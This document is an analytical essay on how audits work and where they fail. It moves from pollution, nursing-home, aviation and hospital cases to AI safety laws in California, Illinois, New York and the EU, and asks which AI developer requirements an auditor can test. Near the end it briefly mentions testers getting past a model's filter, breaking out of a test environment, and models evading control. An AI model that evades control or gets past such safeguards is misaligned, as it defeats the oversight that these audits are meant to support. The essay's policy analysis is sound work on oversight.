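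In the earlier sum, random assignment brings *V*, the value of the client's future business, close to zero. If repeat measurements raise the risk of exposure to 20% and an auditor who is caught loses her certificate, that loss needs to exceed only 26,000 ÷ 0.2, or 130,000 rupees, to deter her. A team that does 15 audits a year at 45,000 rupees each takes in 675,000, so it has much more to lose. This calculation gives a reason to expect the parts to work together, but it doesn't measure their separate effects. The researchers specified no punishment for inaccurate auditors in the first year.

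Another experiment could separate the effects of the four parts by testing all 16 combinations of them, with about 30 plants in each group if the sample stayed at 473. Researchers could then estimate the average effect of each part, but they would need many more plants to tell which combinations worked best. Without such a study, a regulator that wants similar results has to adopt the whole package or guess which parts it can leave out.

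Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Pollution suits this kind of reform because a second person can measure it with the same equipment. Two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an emergency plan is adequate, so unconscious bias can affect their judgements more and a repeat audit is less likely to expose it.

### Remedies and their costs

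Auditors could physically test controls instead of only reading about them, but testing costs more. In Gujarat, travel, samples and laboratory work cost 26,000 rupees, more than the average price of an entire audit under the usual arrangement. Tests can also interrupt production, and some are too dangerous to run. At Longford, an auditor could safely have asked for the hazard study and questioned the operators instead. That would have required an auditor who understood gas plants, so expertise may be a larger expense than physical tests.

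Honest auditors usually bid higher, so a low price can be a sign that auditors are skipping the work. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom: Rubber-Stamp Audits*, urges company boards to question cheap reports from what he calls "audit mills" on their technology suppliers' controls. A board can ask how many hours the auditors spent and which tests they ran.

Unannounced visits give organisations less chance to stage good practice for the auditor. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes investigations by Transparentem, a workers' rights organisation, that revealed serious and widespread attempts to hide labour abuses from auditors in countries including India, Malaysia and Myanmar. But auditors need a right of entry to make unannounced visits, and some of their journeys will be wasted. Unannounced visits also do nothing about an auditor who is willing to lie. They probably would not have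 helped much at Longford either, because the hazard study was missing whether or not an auditor was expected.

Repeating some audits can expose careless and dishonest auditors. If a repeat costs as much as the original, repeating one audit in five adds 20% to the bill. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be, which is a considerable deterrent. The repeat has to come soon after the audit. In Gujarat, half of the repeats took place within ten days. If someone had returned to Ali Enterprises ten days after RINA's inspectors and found the exits locked, RINA would have found it harder to argue that conditions had changed.

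The people who repeat the audits need to be independent too. Gujarat used colleges that could never compete for the audits they were checking. Elsewhere, a regulator can examine the auditors' own records. In *Building Trust* (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, reported that almost a third of the 48 financial auditors it reviewed had likely breached specific independence rules. Nine could not show how they had met the rules on rotation, which limit how long an auditor may serve the same listed company. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that auditors follow independence rules just because the rules exist, although these findings do not prove that the audits were wrong.

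Rotating auditors is a weak remedy by itself. Gujarat already required plants to change audit firms after three years, and 29% of readings were still false. The next firm also wanted the plant's business. Each new auditor must also spend time learning how the plant works.

Paying auditors through a third party addresses this directly, if the third party also chooses them. In Gujarat, the higher fee would have added 21,000 rupees per plant, or about 9.9 million rupees ($200,000) a year for all 473 plants. That is cheap if it reduces pollution across two industrial regions. The researchers raised the money themselves, so their experiment did not test a pool funded by the audited companies.

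*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a pool for AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, so companies would not pay them directly. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report, which would give the fund the same reason to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would require passing and enforcing a law.

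Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers could use. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people with the skills to assess AI come from AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Excluding them would leave the fund with fewer experts to choose from, but if it accepted them, it could at least avoid assigning them to companies in which they held shares.

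## What happens after an audit, and whether safety improves

After an auditor reports that a nursing home's generator is dead, someone has to repair it before the home is any safer, and someone else should check the repair.

Auditors usually send the organisation a draft report first, so that it can point out mistakes and say whether it agrees. The final report sets out the findings and recommendations, often with the organisation's reply. The organisation then takes corrective action, which the auditor or a regulator verifies by reviewing documents or inspecting again. To check that a backup generator has been repaired, for example, they might accept a letter saying that it works or return to start it themselves.

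The draft stage makes reports more accurate. HHS OIG revised the text of *Pennsylvania Could Better Ensure That Nursing Homes Comply With Federal Requirements* after the state clarified the facts about a brief pause in its complaint investigations, but kept its findings and recommendations. Organisations can also use the draft stage to press for more favourable wording. CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, complained that the Australian National Audit Office's *Aviation Safety Compliance Follow-up Audit* (2002) had downplayed its achievements. The auditors printed the complaint in their summary.

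Most public auditors can only recommend changes. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aviation Safety Compliance* (1999) acknowledged that the Civil Aviation Safety Authority did not have to accept and implement every recommendation it received, since some might become outdated and others might cost too much. Auditors exert pressure mainly through publicity, by presenting their reports to Parliament, whose committees can question the officials responsible.

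A regulator has more power over the companies it supervises than auditors have over the regulator. CASA risks little more than criticism if it ignores the auditors, but it can suspend or cancel an airline's certificate, which may force the airline to stop flying. It can also help prosecutors take offenders to court. According to the Australian National Audit Office, a tribunal and the Federal Court decided 29 challenges to CASA's civil enforcement actions, such as certificate cancellations, in 2000–01 and overturned only four of the actions.

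### Open and closed recommendations

HHS OIG publishes the status of its recommendations on a public tracker. In 2022 it audited Pennsylvania's and Washington State's oversight of nursing homes (HHS OIG, *Washington State Did Not Ensure That Selected Nursing Homes Complied*). Auditors visited 20 homes unannounced in each state and found deficiencies at every one.

| | Pennsylvania | Washington State (February 2026) |
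|---|---|---|
| State's response | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Agreed with everything |
| Recommendations | 8 | 3 |
| Closed as implemented | 5 | 0 |
| Closed with an acceptable alternative | 3 | 0 |
| Open | 0 | 3 |

One state agreed with every recommendation but had closed none of them, while another had closed all of its recommendations without saying whether it agreed. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an organisation's agreement is weak evidence that it will act.

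The labels "open" and "closed" can also mislead. Washington told the auditors that it had a plan to review all 20 homes, so some of the problems behind an "open" recommendation may have been fixed long ago. Conversely, a problem may remain after a recommendation is closed. HHS OIG recommended that Pennsylvania work with the federal agency CMS on a plan to address whatever was preventing more frequent inspections of homes with repeated high-risk deficiencies. In September 2025, HHS OIG closed that recommendation as implemented, but Pennsylvania could satisfy it by writing a plan, even if inspectors visited those homes no more often than before.

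A recommendation can also be closed without any action, as HHS OIG's recommendation on mandatory fire safety training was. An organisation that says it has "closed 90% of audit recommendations" may therefore be counting recommendations it carried out, recommendations for which the auditors accepted a substitute, and recommendations the auditors stopped pursuing.

Auditors can prevent some of this by recommending specific actions. "Inspect these 30 homes every six months" is harder to close with paperwork alone than "develop a plan for more frequent inspections".

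### Returning to check

The strongest form of follow-up is a second audit. In 1999, the Australian National Audit Office made 13 recommendations to CASA, which agreed to all of them but had a reservation about part of one. The auditors reported again in June 2002, about two and a half years later.

| Result in 2002 | Subjects of the 1999 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Addressed, or substantially so (8) | Inspections before certificate renewal; financial checks; surveillance of the riskiest operators; feedback to local offices; managing a new inspection method; risk assessment; enforcement against repeat offenders; annual corporate plans |
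| Partly implemented (4) | Analysis of safety data; performance measures; quality checks on inspectors' work; tracking of recommendations |
| No longer relevant (1) | Coordination between offices that shared an operator |

The auditors tested the fixes against evidence. In 1999, for example, they had recommended that CASA direct surveillance to the highest-risk operators. In 2002, they took the ten operators with the highest risk scores at each local office and checked whether CASA had inspected them. CASA had adequately covered 85% of these operators. The share of inspectors' time spent on surveillance had also risen, from 15–17% in the first audit to 52% in the first nine months of 2001–02, although CASA had doubted the accuracy of the data behind the earlier figure.

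All four unfinished items concerned CASA's ability to learn about its own work. Three of them were among the seven recommendations that the auditors had told CASA to prioritize. CASA had addressed only three of those seven, compared with five of the other six. The most likely reason is that the priorities were harder, but a count of completed recommendations would have hidden the gap between the two groups.

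One unfinished recommendation was that CASA track the recommendations it received. By then, CASA had compiled a list of 335 from outside reviews since 1995. It estimated that it had completed the work on about 280, but it had formally closed only 44. CASA blamed a lack of resources and said that the many inquiries into its work had strained its staff to the limit. Auditing can therefore delay improvements. If every accident report, parliamentary inquiry and audit produces its own list, the people who should be making the improvements spend their time answering questions about them.

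The Australian National Audit Office found a similar weakness in how CASA followed up with airlines and other operators. Inspectors issued formal requests for corrective action, and the operators replied that they had fixed the problem. In some cases CASA accepted the reply, found the same breach at a later audit, and issued another request without further comment or penalty. The operator may have corrected the one faulty record the inspector saw without fixing the cause.

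CASA pointed out that it was issuing far fewer of these requests to airlines than two years before, and credited the airlines' preventive work. That may be right, but less thorough inspections would also have produced fewer requests, and most of the inspection records were too thin for the auditors to tell how much testing the inspectors had done.

Fixes can also fail to last. By the end of 2001, CASA had reviewed the quality of about ten of its new-style inspections, which the auditors considered slow progress. When the auditors examined CASA's surveillance again for their 2022 report, CASA had no process for checking quality. A single follow-up audit two or three years after the first cannot detect a control that lapses later.

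### Inspections and workplace injuries

A follow-up audit can show that an organisation made the changes it promised. Researchers need to compare audited organisations with similar ones that were not audited to find out whether audits reduce injuries.

Comparing injury rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces, or before and after an inspection, can mislead. Levine (2012), an economist, described two of the problems to a congressional subcommittee. Inspectors often visit workplaces because of accidents or complaints, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections help. Injury rates also usually fall after a sudden rise, so a workplace inspected after a bad year will probably improve even if the inspection does nothing useful.

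Random inspections in California avoided both problems. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 uninspected workplaces in the same industries and regions. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

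They measured injuries from insurance claims because companies' injury logs are unreliable for this purpose. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the company to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even as the workplace becomes safer. According to Levine, the injury rates that very large factories reported in the late 1980s more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Anyone who judges an audit by the number of incidents reported afterwards faces the same problem.

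The researchers also found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, but their estimates don't rule out some harm. Their best estimate was that inspections raised sales by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

A review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate", although Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. Cal/OSHA had picked the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list from which it picked. They had to find a comparison group by matching, and that group might have included workplaces that Cal/OSHA selected but never inspected. The reviewers are right that this design is weaker than a clinical trial, but they also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

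The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

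That figure understates the effect of an actual visit. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces chosen, and they also visited 24% of those not chosen at some point in the following three years. The lottery therefore changed the share of workplaces inspected by about 56 percentage points. If inspections caused the whole 3% difference, the effect per inspected workplace would be roughly

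3% ÷ 0.56 ≈ 5%

This is approximate because many of the visits to the comparison group came late in the period. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. The 3% figure has the advantage that the researchers committed to the analysis behind it in advance.

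Even a small effect could justify the expense. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400. Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate is that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which works out to about $4,250 per injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well.

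These inspections were backed by enforcement powers, so the results do not transfer directly to audits. Levine suggests that inspections might improve compliance because companies fix a violation, learn something useful from the inspector or become more aware of safety. An auditor who can only make recommendations could also inform companies and raise their awareness, but they would be freer to ignore her. In the Gujarat experiment, more truthful audits led plants to cut pollution, but those plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

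To measure what enforcement adds, a regulator could randomly assign workplaces to three groups. The first would get an ordinary inspection, the second would get the same visit but receive only recommendations, and the third would get no visit. Inspectors would still have to act on any immediate danger to life, which would slightly weaken the comparison.

### Hospitals during inspection weeks

American hospitals can qualify for Medicare payments by passing a state inspection or by obtaining accreditation from a private body. The largest of these bodies, the Joint Commission, sends surveyors to hospitals unannounced, typically every 18 to 36 months.

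Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during survey weeks from 2008 to 2012 with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of the survey-week patients died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval was 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small.

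The researchers checked the result by randomly assigning survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times. The fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the random ones. At major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was larger, at 0.38 points, but less certain.

It is not clear why fewer patients died. The researchers found no significant change in the other measures they examined, including a common hospital infection and deaths from cardiac arrest. In *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, Miller reports that the researchers thought doctors and nurses might be more vigilant when they know someone is watching.

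Mortality returned to its usual level after the surveyors left, so whatever lowered it was tied to their presence rather than their recommendations. An improvement lasting one week in every hundred makes a hospital only slightly safer overall. The study also could not detect slower benefits. If a hospital spent the six months after a survey replacing faulty monitors, any lives saved would fall outside the three weeks the study covered.

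The result also gives auditors reason for caution. Even on an unannounced visit, everyone knows within an hour that the auditors have arrived, and the practice they then observe may be better than usual.

### Accreditation and selection

In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) used the records of more than four million older patients to compare outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that relied on state inspections.

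| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers made four main comparisons, shown in the first four rows of the table. Each extra comparison adds a chance of finding a difference by luck, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125. Only the difference in medical readmissions met that threshold. The difference in deaths from medical conditions had a p-value of 0.03, and Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is fair under their rule, but the study cannot rule out that the 0.4 percentage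 point difference in deaths is real, which would be a difference of one death per 250 patients.

It also cannot show what would happen without any outside examination, because both groups were examined. State inspectors usually came every year, more often than the Joint Commission. The two groups could look the same even if state inspections and private accreditation each prevented many deaths.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is reasonable, since checking how a hospital stores its medicines may do little for a patient with pneumonia. But the Joint Commission's supporters should then name the outcomes they expect accreditation to improve, so researchers can test those instead.

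Hospitals also choose whether to seek accreditation, so the two groups differ in many other ways. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, but could not adjust for every difference. They expected richer hospitals to be more likely to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look more effective than it is, but they still found little benefit.

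Other studies look more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. Some of these studies, however, compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards to those that did not. A well-run hospital is likely to have both good compliance and low mortality, even if the standards have no effect.

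Levine shows how selection can make an ineffective safety programme appear to work. He describes a voluntary American programme that only admits workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods are useless. Two years later, some of the companies will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have low injury rates and a record of improvement since they adopted the methods.

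Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same organisations over time and comparing them with others that did not change. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* took this approach and found no significant overall improvement after accreditation. Deaths in hospital may have increased. The researchers suggested that accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but were not sure this explained the possible increase.

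The airline industry has the same difficulty. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, keeps a registry of airlines that have passed its operational safety audit and publishes accident rates for airlines on and off the registry. An airline with new aircraft, well-paid mechanics and a strict national regulator is more likely to pass, and would probably have fewer accidents even without the audit. Comparing each airline's accident rate before and after it joined would be fairer, but accidents are so rare that researchers could learn almost nothing from one airline's record. At one accident per million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would average one accident a decade. Researchers would need to pool the records of many airlines over many years and allow for the improvements that airlines off the registry made in the same period.

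## The standards AI developers can be audited against

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the duty begins in 2028. But California, New York and the European Union have also written requirements that an auditor could use as criteria. Under most of them, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework but can decide much of its content.

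### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies above the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

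A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. It must also publish a report with each new model and send summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

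Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. If a thief has copied a model but not yet used it, the developer may have nothing to report. An auditor who found the theft would be in the same position as the auditors who found nursing homes without carbon monoxide detectors.

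Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. In September 2026 the state added two laws about the auditors.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. A July draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The signed version, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and requires an existing state agency to publish criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. It does not require developers to hire a designated auditor, but they might want to, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence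 if someone sues over harm from their model.

AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors rather than developers. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. According to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot evaluate their own work, and anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The signed law prohibits this only during the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as the audit ends.

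AB 1405 makes it harder to present an incomplete audit as a complete one, because the auditor's report must list anything within the audit's scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence or access.

### Illinois and the annual audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and the same ten subjects. But developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and from 1 January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*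 (2026).

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. The incident-reporting deadline and the whistleblower protections are outside that section. An auditor can still check incident handling indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to report every incident within 72 hours, the auditor can check whether it kept that promise. She has less to check if the developer says only that it will comply with its legal duties.

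Under the Illinois law, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and make recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. These requirements cover most of a four-part audit finding: the law and the developer's framework supply the criteria, the deviation is the condition, and the explanation could contain the cause. The law does not require the fourth part, the effect. An auditor could therefore report that a developer skipped a promised test without discussing the possible consequences, although professional auditing standards may lead her to discuss them.

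The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest bribes, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the following year, as the plants in Gujarat could. The state already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. If the legislature changed the law, the state could use a similar fee to pay auditors from a central pool.

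Access may be a more immediate problem. The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The law doesn't expressly entitle her to interview engineers or try to break out of a test environment. The company may also make her read documents on its premises and limit her notes and copies. It has good reasons to protect its secrets, but without a record of her evidence, the auditor can't easily defend a disputed finding, and nobody can later check how she reached a favourable one.

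Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons permit.

The first reports may also have little evidence to draw on, because Illinois law requires developers to have a framework from the same day it requires them to hire an auditor. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 can test the design of the controls, but will have only a few weeks of operation under the Illinois law to examine. A company that has followed a Californian framework since 2026 could choose to give the auditor two years of records.

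### New York and the federal government

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* then repealed and replaced it. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, while the final version follows California's definition. As the governor announced it in December 2025, the act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation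 and $3 million for later ones.

The regulator may be the most useful part of New York's law for an auditor. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a new office within the department to administer it. That office could turn a general duty into a numbered list of things to check, as CMS did for nursing homes.

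Congress could replace some of the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, says that the bill, called the FRONTIER Act, would also create an emergency power and override state law in three functions. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

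An earlier federal draft would have set a penalty of $1 million per violation and had a government centre license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Those terms may not apply to the FRONTIER Act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still use the accord as criteria. The auditor could easily check whether a company had appointed an external auditor and formed a committee, but the accord would be a weak basis for judging whether either did any good.

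### The European Union

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches a year later.

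The act describes the duties in a few lines, and the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act, or they can try to show it another way. Those that sign agree to write a framework, follow it and regularly assess whether they are doing so. They also agree to report incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health. Unlike California's law, the EU code makes the theft of weights reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

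The code also expects signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. It allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. These evaluations are product tests rather than performance audits. An evaluator could find that a model can help someone write a computer virus without learning whether the company reviews its access logs.

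The table compares the signed laws.

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Outside audit required? | Who picks and pays | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Follow own framework; report on new models; report incidents in 15 days | No | Not applicable | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
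| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Show expertise and independence; report yearly | No | Developer may pay | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls needed under state law | Register; stay independent; disclose gaps | No | Developer may pay | Removal from register and referral to enforcers | January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours | Yes, every year | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Framework and audit: January 2028 |
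| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Publish framework; report incidents in 72 hours | No | Not applicable | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models; reduce risks; secure them; report serious incidents | No, but the code expects outside model evaluations | Developer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025; fines: August 2026 |

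For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

### A standard the company can rewrite

California and Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A sensible argument for this approach is that legislators don't know which safeguards will suit next year's models, and a detailed rule could go out of date, as happened with the fire code for nursing homes. A company's engineers know more and can revise a framework in weeks. Published frameworks also let outsiders see which companies promise less than others.

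A drawback of auditing an AI developer against its own safety policy is that the developer can lower the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main published safety policy since 2023, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

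Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The first argument may well be right, and the pledge could make the world more dangerous if a pause by one company only hands the lead to a less careful one.

But the change matters to an auditor even if it was wise. Suppose a company following Anthropic's policy kept developing a powerful model although its safeguards were not ready. An auditor could have written a finding under the old policy in January, but not under the new one in March if a competitor was close behind, even though the model and the safeguards were the same.

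In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and described its scaling policy as voluntary, so the rewritten policy may not have been legally binding. An auditor first has to establish which document the law makes binding. She can also audit the voluntary one, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no penalty under SB 53 unless it also made a misleading statement about its safety.

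SB 53 would not have prevented a similar change to the binding framework. A company can make a material change without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it does, the public may be reading a framework that the company has already replaced.

An auditor can limit the damage from changes to a company's framework by keeping dated copies of it. She should compare the company's conduct each day with the framework in force that day, so that a change on 10 March does not excuse a breach on 1 March. She can also print the old and new promises side by side and let readers judge whether the standard has fallen.

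These laws may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks. For example, one developer might promise to review every serious security alert within 24 hours, while a rival promises "appropriate monitoring". Suppose each then has ten serious alerts and takes three days to review each one. The first has violated its framework ten times and could owe up to $10 million in California, if a court treated each late review as a separate violation. The second can argue that three days was appropriate, which gives the first a legal reason to adopt the vaguer wording.

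The ban on misleading statements doesn't stop developers from making vague promises, because a vague promise is hard to prove false. Minimum requirements written by someone other than the developer would help more. If New York's regulator required every developer to review serious alerts within 24 hours, a careful developer would lose nothing by promising to do so.

### Which requirements an auditor could test

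An auditor could check some of the requirements in the laws and frameworks in an afternoon, but no one knows how to measure others. The table sorts some typical requirements. The two about access and safeguards depend on what the company promises in its framework.

| Requirement | Evidence | Can an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a changed framework within 30 days | Dated copies and internal approvals | Yes |
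| Send summaries of internal risks every three months | Four submissions a year | Yes |
| Report an incident in time | Alerts, staff messages and the date of the report | Yes, once she settles when the clock started |
| Record who opens the model's weights | Access logs, and a trial login that should appear in them | Yes |
| Apply adequate safeguards | Test results and the reasons for the company's decision | With judgement |
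| Redact only what is necessary | The full and redacted reports | With judgement |
| Give senior staff real authority over safety | Decisions they made, and whether anyone overruled them | With judgement |
| Keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low | No agreed evidence | No |
| Ensure that a model will not evade control | Tests that cover only some situations | No |

Even the easier requirements, such as reporting incidents on time, take some care to audit. The auditor should start from the developer's alarms and internal messages rather than its list of submitted reports, and must decide in advance when the reporting period begins. Suppose an alert sounds on Monday, an engineer confirms the problem on Thursday, the company's lawyers agree the following Tuesday that it counts as an incident, and the company reports it on Wednesday. In Illinois, the 72-hour period begins when the developer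 learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The report was three days late if that happened on Thursday, but within the deadline if it happened on Tuesday.

It is harder to judge whether safeguards are adequate, but an auditor can ask what attack the company expected a safeguard to stop, whether anyone tried that attack, and what happened. If testers got past a filter in 40 of 100 attempts and the company released the model anyway, the auditor can ask who accepted that result and why. Two competent auditors might still disagree about whether 40 was too many, but they would be less likely to disagree if the framework had set a limit of ten.

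Companies can make a requirement easier to audit by stating it more precisely. An auditor needs judgement to check "we restrict access to our weights", but can check "we remove a person's access on the day they leave" by comparing a list of leavers with a list of accounts. However, a company may choose a precise requirement because it is easy to measure rather than because it protects anyone.

Rewording the last two requirements will not make them testable at present. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. An auditor couldn't confirm a very low probability anyway, because supporting a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year would take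 almost 30,000 years without one.

Tests of the model itself provide some evidence sooner, but researchers have not agreed on a test that shows how a model would behave in situations unlike the ones tested. The auditor can check that the company ran the tests it promised, recorded its assumptions and gave the results to the people who approved the release. She can then report that the company followed its method, but she should not report that the model is safe.

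### General standards and certificates

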